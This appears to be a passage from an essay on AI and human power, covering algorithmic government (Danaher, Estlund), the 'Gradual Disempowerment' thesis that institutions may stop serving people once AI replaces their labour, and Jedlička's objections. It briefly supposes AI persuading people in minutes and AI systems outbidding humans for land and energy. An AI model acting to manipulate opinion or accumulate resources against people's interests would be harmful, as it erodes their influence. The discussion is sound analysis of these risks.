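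None of these experiments measured final goals. People mostly support a tax because of what they think it will do, so their opinion of it is more like the owner's wish for a second branch than the wish for a secure income. An AI that can change such an opinion in 14 minutes may have much less effect on a final goal. But nobody has yet followed people through years of living with an agent that also chooses which options and experiences to offer them.

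### Decisions the public can't follow

The bakery owner agreed to use an agent, but if the council used one to decide on planning permission, the owner would have to accept its decisions without having agreed to its use.

The philosopher John Danaher discussed this problem in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms shape or make the decisions. He argued that for a public decision to be legitimate, good results aren't enough, and people must also be able to understand how officials reach it and take part in the process. His argument follows the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund argued that someone may know best and still have no right to rule, because other people can reasonably refuse to accept their authority. With an algorithm, people may not even be able to follow the reasoning they are supposed to accept.

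Danaher considered two responses and doubted that either would work. Governments could resist using algorithms, but they might then make worse decisions and, for example, catch less tax fraud. Or they could accommodate algorithms by adding human reviewers or helping people understand the systems. But reviewers may not be able to follow a complex system either, and people's understanding may not improve as fast as the algorithms do.

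Hardly anyone understands tax law now, and even fewer people help to write it, but a lawyer can find an unfair clause, a journalist can write about it and an opposition party can promise to repeal it. Perhaps it is enough that some people outside the government can follow and challenge each decision. AI could help them if they have systems as capable as the government's and access to the same records. If the council's AI refuses the bakery an extension, the owner's agent could check the refusal against every similar case in the city, which few owners could afford to have a lawyer do today.

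### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think the danger goes beyond decisions that people can't follow. Two of them also worked on *Who's in Charge?*, so the papers aren't entirely independent warnings. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People therefore influence institutions by being useful, as well as on purpose as voters and customers. A government that harms its people's health or education loses tax revenue, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

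About 60% of US economic output pays for labour. If AI did most of that work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. The comparison has limits, since Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was already democratic when it found the oil.

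People also can't simply rely on one institution to protect them from another. For example, the state could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for that income even though it no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence over the economy, culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment makes absolute disempowerment more likely, since people without influence can't do much if their income stops.

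They argue that all this could happen even if every AI does what its user asks. Suppose a council bans advertising signs on the pavement of a street with 100 shops. An exemption would earn a shop $1,000 a year, but each sign would make the street less pleasant and cost every shop $20. Applying used to take $1,500 worth of an owner's time, so nobody did it, but an agent can now apply for $10. Each owner's agent correctly calculates that applying would leave its owner $970 better off, and the council grants all the requests. Every shop then gains $1,000 from its own sign, loses $2,000 from the 100 signs and pays $10 for the application, leaving its owner $1,010 worse off.

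The owners could solve this by agreeing on a rule, as they had before, and their agents might help them negotiate it. The example shows that serving each person's goals separately isn't enough, and that people also need institutions through which they can act together. It doesn't show that obedient agents must lead to disaster.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that people would let those institutions slip out of their control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more detailed objection. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but Jedlička argues that they leave out the reactions that would slow the process: people form movements, governments change course and countries adopt technology at different speeds. In earlier upheavals, people seldom drifted towards disaster without resisting.

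Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect, not only to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of losing power to AI could cause a political upheaval long before AI could run a government. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

The objection is a reason to think a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely. California's law on dismissals is a small reaction of the kind Jedlička describes. But such resistance may fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

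Whether losing daily direction matters may depend largely on when people react. Striking bakers have power only while nobody else can bake, and the same is true of soldiers and tax officials who refuse to work. The power to vote could last longer because it doesn't depend on being useful, but a government that needed nothing from its voters could more easily ignore the result. A bakery owner can wait until an agent disappoints them and then replace it, but citizens may have to decide which powers to keep before anything has gone wrong, while their government still needs them.
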